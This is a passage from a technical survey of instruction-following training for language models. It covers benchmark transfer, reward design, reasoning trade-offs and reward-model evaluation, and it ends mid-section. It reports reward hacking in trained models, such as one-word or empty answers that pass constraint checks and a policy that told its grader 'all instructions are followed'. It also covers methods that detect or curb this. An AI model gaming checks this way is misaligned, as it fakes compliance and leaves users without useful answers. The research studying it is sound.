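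The experiment closest to the two-copy comparison comes from Li and colleagues. They trained one copy of each model on 433 IFEval prompts and another on 2,000 prompts from the data released with IFBench, which does not use the test's prompts. They then tested both copies on IFBench, the remaining IFEval prompts and FollowBench, whose constraints need a judge model. These are the results with DPO:

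| Model | Training prompts | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| | IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| | IFBench's training data | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| | IFEval | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| | IFBench's training data | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

Training on IFEval prompts alone raised Llama's IFBench score by 14 points, slightly more than training on IFBench's own training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice on IFEval teaches only IFEval's own constraint types. Each trained copy of Qwen did better on the test that matched its training, by 8.5 points on IFEval and 2.9 on IFBench, which suggests a modest benefit from familiarity. Llama showed no such benefit. In every case, IFBench scores stayed at least 47 points below IFEval scores, which suggests most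 of the original gap arose because IFBench is harder.

Other factors may have affected the comparison. IFBench's training data includes some of IFEval's constraint types, so both copies practised those. The method also alters constraints to create new variants. A much stronger model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the responses, so the models may have learned from its writing as well as from the constraints. But when they learned from their own responses instead, training on IFEval prompts still raised IFBench scores by 7 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama.

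Some of these gains may not come from training on constraints. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models only on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 on IFBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.9 and 1.6.

However, mathematics training did not seem to teach the models new constraints. When Qwen3-8B-Base had 32 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once fell by 9.8 points after the training. It had become more consistent on prompts it could already handle and less likely to succeed on others. A rise of two or three points on IFBench is therefore weak evidence of transfer between constraints, at least for a base model, but a rise of 15 points would be difficult to explain by greater consistency alone.

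### Transfer to constraints that need a judge

The gains on IFBench look narrower when the test asks for something other than checkable constraints. *LIFT* describes training Qwen2.5-7B either on IFTrain or on LIFT-Train, a set of document-writing tasks whose rewards also cover content:

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
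| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench, English | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training greatly improved scores on the benchmarks designed alongside it but barely changed others. LIFT-Train nearly doubled the LIFT-Bench score but added less than a point on IFBench, even though both involve counting words and controlling format. The paper treats IFBench as close to IFTrain's distribution, which fits the overlap between their constraint lists. The changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough to be noise.

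Training transferred better when the constraints were of the same kind but the layout differed. When AI21 Labs trained Qwen3-32B only on documents with outlines, the model's score on tasks without outlines rose from 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.90 after training on both. Training only on tasks without outlines raised the score on documents with outlines from 0.69 to 0.80, compared with 0.92 after training on both.

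Yoon and colleagues found larger losses than *LIFT* did. Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, their models scored higher after training in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning fell from 18.1 to 12.4 on AdvancedIF. With reasoning, it gained nearly four points on ComplexBench's format constraints, the kind most similar to its training, but scored lower on the other three kinds. These benchmarks also test content, so a model can lose points by writing worse answers without becoming worse at recognizing constraints.

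Gains from training with rubrics can transfer well even when the training set is small. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 examples with expert rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 points. Every training prompt was a single message, yet some of the largest gains came in conversations. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, the model's score for remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. On AdvancedIF's system-prompt tasks, it gained 12.4 points. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a system prompt resembles the long lists of requirements in the training prompts, because both require the model to keep following many conditions as it writes.

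## What training on constraints does to a model's other abilities

The training that raised Tülu 3 8B's IFBench score by 19 points had little effect on its knowledge or reasoning, but it made the model's answers to ordinary requests much worse. Before and after the training, Pyatkin and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2 and three tests with fixed answers: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

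| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The AlpacaEval win rate fell by more than a third. The GSM8K drop is about 15 problems out of 1,319, which could be due to chance. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so its drop of 2.3 points is probably real, though small.

Qwen2.5-7B scored far lower after the same kind of training, with 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K. That run started from a base model with no earlier scores for comparison, so these results aren't evidence of a loss.

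Mathematics scores also held steady in another experiment. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that training Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, with a rule-based checker raised its IFEval score from 73.9 to 88.9. Its score on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, went from 87.6 to 87.8. If constraint training does damage other abilities, tests with short, fixed answers may not detect it.

### Compliant answers that don't help

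Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts, removing the constraints from the prompts it saw so that it would judge only how well each response answered the request. On both benchmarks, the model met more constraints after the training but received lower ratings than before.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a judge that isn't told about the ban on repeated words will mark down even a good attempt at the tiramisu recipe. But a model can follow the rule and still write the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues' model abandoned the flower-shop problem and repeated its keywords in bold instead.

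Yoon and colleagues measured response quality in the five setups whose average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 with training. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request, and the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Ratings fell by 2.05 points on the prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterwards, so many of the new passes came with worse answers.

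The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from Ai2's OLMo 3 family, with one checkpoint in each pair saved after DPO and the other after RLVR. In every pair, the RLVR version met more constraints and gave worse answers. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so training on constraints may not be the only cause.

This is reward hacking, and it can happen even when the checker works correctly. GRPO reinforces an empty response that passes as much as a good one, and for many constraints the empty response is easier to produce. For example, a one-word answer can't repeat a word too often or exceed a length limit.

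*LIFT* reports that when AI21 Labs trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the median length of its responses to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1.

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and received full marks. Another asked how many solutions an equation had and required quotation marks nested at least three deep. The model again received full marks, for a long string of nested quotation marks around ascending numbers.

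The collapse does not seem to have spread to every kind of prompt. This model's AdvancedIF score was only 1.8 points lower after 180 steps, and a model that answered everything in 28 words would surely have done much worse on its long conversations. The shortcut may depend partly on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Tülu 3's lower AlpacaEval score shows that the damage can also affect responses to requests with no added constraint.

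### Adding answer quality to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by bringing back a reward model. For each response, let *V* be the checker's reward and *S* the reward model's score. The combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 as the threshold because it was close to the reward model's average score. Suppose the tiramisu constraint is worth one point. A compliant recipe that scores above 7 earns 2, a compliant list of unrelated words that scores below 7 earns 0.5, and a good recipe that repeats words earns 0. The word list still earns more than the good recipe that repeats words, but it now earns less than a recipe that is both good and compliant.

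| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided most of the AlpacaEval loss, but it also eliminated more than half of the IFEval gain and about three quarters of the IFBench gain. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the drop in compliance as slight, but 14.6 points on IFBench seems larger than that. Other differences between the runs may explain part of the drop. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps and drew eight responses per prompt, while the standard setup drew 16 and typically ran for about 2,000 steps.

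The rule has two weaknesses. Quality can change the reward by at most 1.5 points, so in a prompt with several constraints, a poor answer that meets all of them can earn a higher reward than a good answer that meets only one. A reward model's scores also aren't comparable across prompts, so a threshold of 7 may be easy to pass for one request and nearly impossible for another. At either extreme, every compliant response in the group gets the same adjustment, and the model learns nothing about which compliant answer was better.

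Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, instead used a judge model to check whether a response does what the user wanted. A response earns a reward only if it passes this check, called IntentCheck, and all the constraint checks, so a word list would earn nothing.

They also tested separately for reward hacking with "trip wires", instructions that invite a known shortcut and come with programs that detect it. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a model takes the shortcut if it just writes the word "title" inside the brackets. Trip wires don't count toward the reward, so training gives a model no incentive to evade them. Although the judge's task was to reject shortcuts, IntentCheck only cut the share of trip wires on which a model took one from 14.5% to 7.6%.

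The four models that Guo and colleagues trained showed almost no loss elsewhere. The table gives the changes in points, with the last column averaging 12 tests of general ability:

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +11.1 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +6.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.2 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +8.0 | +4.2 | 0.0 |

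Scores on MT-Bench, in which a judge rates answers in short conversations, rose slightly for all four, whereas Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval fell. IntentCheck may not be the only reason for the difference. Guo and colleagues used 3,625 training prompts, compared with 60,000 to 100,000 in most of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, and chose prompts that were neither trivial nor impossible for a strong model. Their checks also included criteria on style and coherence.

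### Using the model's own expectations

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training instead of a reward model or a judge, either of which would take up memory and computing time during training. They already kept this copy to limit how far the policy drifted.

The idea comes from splitting the probability of a response *y*, given a request *x* and constraints *c*, with Bayes' rule:

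$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is how well the response satisfies the constraints, which the checker measures. The second, which a checker-only reward leaves out, is how likely the response would be if the request had no constraints. "China" meets its constraint perfectly but is a very unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of alternate history.

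Yoon and colleagues first tried adding this likelihood to the reward. The models learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict and so scores well. CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the frozen model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. It then measures how likely each response is given only the request, averaged over tokens. These two values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the lower and upper limits. During training, a response with likelihood ℓ and checker reward *V* earns

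$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses in a group pass the checker and two of them earn the bonus, those two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if only they had passed.

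Averaged over the five setups, the results were:

| Training | IFBench | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level while retaining about 43% of the IFBench gain. On newly passed prompts, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under the checker reward, so most of the loss was avoidable, at least on the prompts that CALIF learned to pass. Those may be the easier prompts, where a good answer can also meet the constraint. Some of the IFBench gain that CALIF lost may come from prompts where only a bad answer can satisfy the checker.

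Models trained with CALIF also scored higher than before training in 40 of 45 comparisons on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, while models trained with the checker reward did so in 14 of 45. Both methods used the same prompts and training settings, so the reward probably explains the difference. This is the best evidence that constraint training transfers poorly to broader benchmarks partly because of reward hacking, and not only because the constraints are narrow.

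CALIF assumes that the original model already answers requests well. A model that writes poor recipes would receive the bonus for continuing to write them.

### Putting the task itself into the reward

LIFT-Train instead uses constraints that specify what the answer must contain. For example, a section on the history of a hockey championship has to describe the event's origins, so a model can't score well by getting only the format right. Qwen2.5-7B's median response stayed between 389 and 534 words throughout this training, and none of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words.

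The model gained 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench but only 0.9 on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench. *LIFT* describes the latter two gains as small improvements. With AdvancedIF's number of prompts, the 95% confidence interval on a single score is about ±2.4 points, so neither the 0.9-point gain nor the 1.8-point loss after IFTrain is clearly different from zero.

These results are better evidence that the training did no harm than that its gains transferred. If a tenth of the improvement on LIFT-Bench had carried over, the AdvancedIF score would have risen by four points. The LIFT-Bench improvement may also be partly specific to the scoring, because AI21 Labs used the same scoring function as the benchmark's metric and as the training reward. A model could raise its score by learning what the judge accepts, and that judge accepted more than half of the bad texts in the human-checked sample.

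The comparison with IFTrain is confounded, as *LIFT* acknowledges, because the two training sets differ in their prompts as well as their rewards. LIFT-Train's prompts are for documents on encyclopedia topics, which usually run to hundreds of words, while IFTrain's include questions with one-line answers. AI21 Labs partly addressed this by training on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. Responses stayed long, but the topics still differed. A cleaner test would add content criteria to IFTrain's prompts and change nothing else. Yoon and colleagues' experiment comes close because it held the prompts fixed, and its results point in the same direction.

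### Training with expert rubrics

Rubrics can cover both the task and its constraints, and training with them gives better results. He et al. trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on human-written prompts. Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on thousands of expert rubrics and had it write the rest. Compared with experts' rubrics on new prompts, its rubrics had an F1 score of 0.79, up from 0.64 before fine-tuning.

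A second copy of the model learned to grade responses. Its verdicts matched experts' with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for the original model. The improvement mattered because the policy had learned to exploit the original grader by writing claims like "all instructions are followed" in its responses, which the grader accepted. He et al. also added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other odd artifacts and the other against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem.

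After the training, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF and from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge. The MultiChallenge gain is about eight of its 273 tasks, so it could be due to chance. IFEval stayed at 90. AdvancedIF comes from the same company and the same outside supplier of expert prompts as the training data, so the test is close to what the model was trained on.

Mehta and colleagues work at that supplier, Surge AI, so AdvancedIF isn't a fully independent test of their training either. MultiChallenge is a better test because a separate group developed it. After Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, its score rose from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge and from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF. On new prompts similar to those it trained on, it met 73.4% of the criteria, nearly matching a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that hadn't received this training.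 These figures come from a single training run, so a repeat could give noticeably different results.

The two groups disagree about partial credit. He and colleagues got their best AdvancedIF score, 58.1, by rewarding only responses that met every criterion. Rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6. They report 55.7 for an even mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores they list for it average 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mixture did better than rewarding the share alone. Mehta and colleagues rewarded the share of criteria met and argue that this gives the model more to learn from.

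The length of the rubrics may explain the difference. AdvancedIF's rubrics average six to ten criteria, and a large model satisfies all of them fairly often. Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of criteria before training, and the median rubric had 19. If its failures were independent, it would have met all 19 about three times in 100,000 attempts. With an all-or-nothing reward, almost every response would have received the same score, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

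Rubric training has also carried over to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Mehta and colleagues describe training GLM 4.6, a large open model, in a simulated company called CoreCraft, where it handled customer support tasks and earned rewards from expert rubrics. It then improved on three outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
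| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these, since its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with customer support. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics. The model also practised using tools throughout training, and it might have learned many of the same skills from a simple reward for finishing the task.

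Mehta and colleagues checked for reward hacking by reading pairs of responses from before and after the instruction-following training, and saw no systematic decline. This check is weaker than the blind quality ratings that revealed reward hacking in constraint training. Neither they nor He and colleagues report results on AlpacaEval or MMLU, where Tülu 3's scores fell, so rubric training might lower those scores too.

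### Choosing training data for general ability

Developers also want to know whether improving a model's knowledge and reasoning makes it more or less compliant. One way to improve general ability is to fine-tune on fewer, better examples. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selected 10% of the examples in two public datasets. They kept an example if showing it to the model first helped the model predict the correct responses to related prompts.

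With one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected tenth of the data scored 7.7 points higher on GSM8K and 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the same model trained on all of it. With the other dataset, it scored 3.6 points higher on MMLU but 2.6 points lower on GSM8K.

These results say little about constraints, despite the study's vocabulary. Its measure of "instruction-following difficulty" is a ratio of perplexities, where perplexity is how badly a model predicts a text:

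$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

The ratio is low when seeing the instruction *x* makes the response *y* much easier to predict. A 600-word blog post can have a low ratio even if the instruction set a 400-word limit, because the topic alone makes most of the post's words easier to predict. Han and Huang evaluated their models on knowledge, reasoning and judged answer quality, but without a benchmark such as IFEval, we can't tell whether the selected data made the models better or worse at following instructions.

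### Training for reasoning

The effect of reasoning training is better documented. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a test of 420 math problems with one to three checkable constraints each, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

They then trained base models on mathematics using several methods. In the table, compliance is the percentage of MathIF prompts on which a model met every constraint, and accuracy is its average score on mathematics benchmarks.

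| Mathematics training | Qwen2.5-7B compliance | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 7.9 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 | 8.6 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 32.6 |
| The same, with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 32.7 |

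Fine-tuning halved Qwen2.5-7B's compliance. The drops for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were about two points, or eight prompts, and could be due to chance. With the format reward, a small bonus for marking where its reasoning began and ended, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its compliance. Some of the loss may therefore come from reasoning that ends up in the answer, where it can break a word limit or a ban on commas.

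These results seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that training only on mathematics raised IFEval scores by six to eight points, but MathIF's prompts usually require long reasoning and IFEval's rarely do. A model could become more reliable on short everyday requests and still break a rule about commas while solving a competition problem.

Fu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning lowers compliance because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Models complied less when they reasoned for longer, but harder problems also take longer, which could also explain the correlation. The researchers therefore lengthened a small model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and the share of constraints it met fell steadily. In another experiment, they trained the same model with different limits on response length. Compliance was 19.1%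 with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and 14.3% with 8,000, while mathematics accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. The difference in compliance is only 20 prompts, but it fits their explanation.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% without further training, but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. Fu and colleagues see an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. But the gain from a simple reminder also suggests that the model could already meet many of these constraints, and that their influence on its output had faded as it reasoned.

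Evidence from outside mathematics goes against a general trade-off. He and colleagues ran four models on AdvancedIF with normal and with minimal reasoning:

| Model | Normal reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 60.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.8 | 58.2 |

None of the models did worse with more reasoning, and two gained more than five points. *The Instruction Gap* (2026), which tested 13 models on questions about company documents, reports a similar result. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 instructions with reasoning switched on and 1,202 with it off. The developers of these models presumably trained them on instructions as well as mathematics, whereas Fu and colleagues' training experiments rewarded only correct answers.

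Later methods aim to restore compliance without weakening reasoning. *RAIN-Merging* combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-tuned one, without further training by gradient descent. It strengthens the model's response to the instructions in a prompt while preserving the format of its reasoning.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) addresses instructions about the reasoning itself, such as a procedure the model should use. Fine-tuning on complete examples of compliant reasoning can make a model copy one narrow style, especially when there are few examples. In reinforcement learning, one local mistake lowers the reward for an entire chain of otherwise good reasoning. The paper instead trains on small edits to the reasoning.

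## How reward models are tested on instruction following

A reward model or judge can protect answer quality during training only if it ranks better responses higher. Developers test this by measuring its ranking accuracy on prompts where people or a program already identified the best response.

### Ranking accuracy

For items with *n* responses, where *y*₁ is the correct one, ranking accuracy (the share of items on which the correct response scores highest) is

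$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x,y_1) > \max_{j\ge 2}\, r(x,y_j)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of items, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt asks for an emoji after every sentence, and a reward model scores the one compliant response 1.2 and the other three 0.9, 1.5 and 0.3. If the compliant response is paired with each of the others, the reward model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. It fails if the four responses are treated as a single item, because one noncompliant response scored higher than the compliant one.

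A reward model that scored responses at random would get 50% of items right when each item has two responses and 25% when each has four. An accuracy of 55% is therefore close to chance with two responses and well above it with four.

### From simple pairs to controlled comparisons

Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The differences between the two responses are subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. The benchmark's four sections are chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, so it gives no separate score for following explicit constraints.

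In tests like this, the better response often comes from a stronger model than the worse response does. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can then succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style, so they mostly used GPT-4o to write both responses. In one item, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat are identical except that the wrong one says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

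RM-Bench tests this bias with three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, got 46.6% of these right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

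RM-Bench has no section on constraints, but a bias toward long, formatted answers would also hurt a reward model on prompts with a word limit or a ban on bullet points. Newer reward models are much less affected by this bias. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists a later Skywork model at 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly on constraints. One part of their benchmark, which is called Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, including IFEval. Four models answered up to 500 prompts from each test, 32 times per prompt, and the test's own checks marked each response as a pass or a failure. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that were too easy or too hard for a model, then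 paired passes with failures from the same model.

The 15 reward models and judges tested chose the passing response in only 54% to 64% of IFEval pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. Most were therefore close to guessing about constraints, although the best of them reached 86% on mathematics.

Reusing IFEval to test reward models has a drawback because developers also use it to score the finished policy. A reward model tuned to IFEval's constraint types could do well on the reward model test and produce a policy with a high IFEval score without being good at judging other constraints.

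### How RewardBench 2 works

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 (2025) are unpublished requests that people typed to a chatbot, and Malik and colleagues made sure that none overlapped with 20 widely used benchmarks. In five of the benchmark's six domains, each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked instead of a slightly different one |
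| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so precise instruction following counts for a sixth of the total although it has only 9% of the prompts.

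The Ties domain tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. Part of the domain score depends on whether the model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

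For example, if the seven colors score between 4.6 and 5.0 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 3.9, the gap between correct and wrong answers (0.7) is larger than the spread among correct answers (0.4). If "green" scored only 4.1, every correct answer would still outscore every wrong one, but the gap would be 0.2 and the spread 0.9. Training on those scores would push a policy toward the highest-scoring color more strongly than away from wrong answers.

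For the precise-instruction items, Malik and colleagues added one of IFBench's types of constraint to a user's request, then used checkers to find one response that met the constraint and three that did not. All four responses come from the same model to keep their quality similar, because it isn't clear whether a poor response that meets a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They also confirmed by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the correct response worse in other ways, and left out the strictest word-level constraints, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

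These choices make the correct answer clear, but they also remove the conflict between quality and following the constraint that causes trouble in training. The items test whether a reward model detects a broken constraint when the responses are otherwise similar, not how it would rank a good recipe that repeats words against a list of unrelated words that doesn't.

### Scores on precise instructions

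Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and high scores on the first version only weakly predicted high scores on the second. Malik and colleagues list 21 top models, all of which scored lower on precise instruction following than in any other domain. The table includes four of those models and two systems from 2026.

| System | Year | Average | Precise instructions |
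|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with rubrics and code | 2026 | 85.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 2026 | 85.0 | n/a |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 84.1 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2025 | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 76.5 | 41.9 |

Models with similar averages can score very differently in a single domain. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is less than three points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but almost 25 points behind on precise instructions. Larger reward models were not clearly better in this domain. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data, and the 70-billion-parameter model had a higher average than the 8-billion-parameter model (76.1 vs. 72.8) but a slightly lower score on precise instructions (41.9 vs. 44.4).

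The two systems from 2026 are judges with extra tools. Weng and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each prompt and a program for any constraint that code could check. The reward averages the rubric score, the share of program checks passed and a judge's overall rating. Training with this reward raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on precise instructions from 61.8 to 71.0, its largest gain in any domain.

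Malik and colleagues used programs to decide which responses were correct, so a system that reproduced those programs exactly would get every item right. The remaining errors may come from programs that check a constraint incorrectly, or from the other two scores outweighing the program's result.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to open when needed. With these, Qwen3.5-27B's average rose from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 when it also had material specific to each item. Pasting the general library into the prompt instead lowered the average to 77.7.

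Written guidance can help even more with constraints. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a judge's attempts at 100 items from each domain and the correct answers. The model then wrote a guide to judging that domain. With the guide, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the remaining precise-instruction items rose from 45.0% to 76.1%. It averaged 86.8% over the five domains other than Ties, compared with 84.7% for the 2025 Skywork model.

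Only 60 precise-instruction items remained for that test, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points. The judge may also have learned this benchmark's criteria for correctness from the guide.

Recent general models can still do badly without such help. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) report that GPT-5.4 got only 34.0% of these items right with reasoning switched off. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. Telling it to focus on explicit constraints did not help, but averaging eight ratings per response raised its accuracy to 48.8%.

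Coarse ratings probably explain part of this. A compliant response and one that misses a single constraint can easily both get an 8, but averaging several ratings can separate them. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties, so their judge scores aren't directly comparable with these.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on RewardBench 2's instruction-following items. Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4% when comparing two responses at a time. Wen, Niu and colleagues consider these items close to saturated and built a harder test.

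### How IF-RewardBench ranks responses

IF-RewardBench, released in March 2026, tests whether a judge can rank several responses instead of just picking the best. Ranking is closer to how a judge is used in GRPO, which trains a model on the scores of a whole group of responses.

The benchmark has 842 instructions, of which 393 are single messages, 202 are longer conversations and 247 include a system prompt. Each instruction has an average of 5.4 constraints, which cover content, style, situation, length and format. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions. The 6,011 responses come from 16 models, but all the responses to any one instruction come from the same model.

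Programs checked the responses where the original benchmark supplied checking programs, and people judged the rest. Two annotators independently marked whether each response met each constraint. They agreed 92% of the time, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

Wen and colleagues then had to decide which responses were better. Simply counting constraints would treat a missed word limit and a missed topic as equally serious. They therefore recorded a preference only when one response was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. If *j*ₖ is 1 when a response meets constraint *k* and 0 when it doesn't, response *v* beats response *u* when

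$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose a prompt has three constraints. Response A meets the first two, B meets only the first, and C meets only the third. A is preferred to B because it meets every constraint that B meets, plus one more. There is no recorded preference between A and C, even though A meets more constraints, because C meets one that A misses.

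Annotators also removed unclear preferences, such as those where the losing response was better written. They kept 71% of the candidates, leaving 9,145 preferences, or about 11 per instruction.

### How well judges and reward models rank

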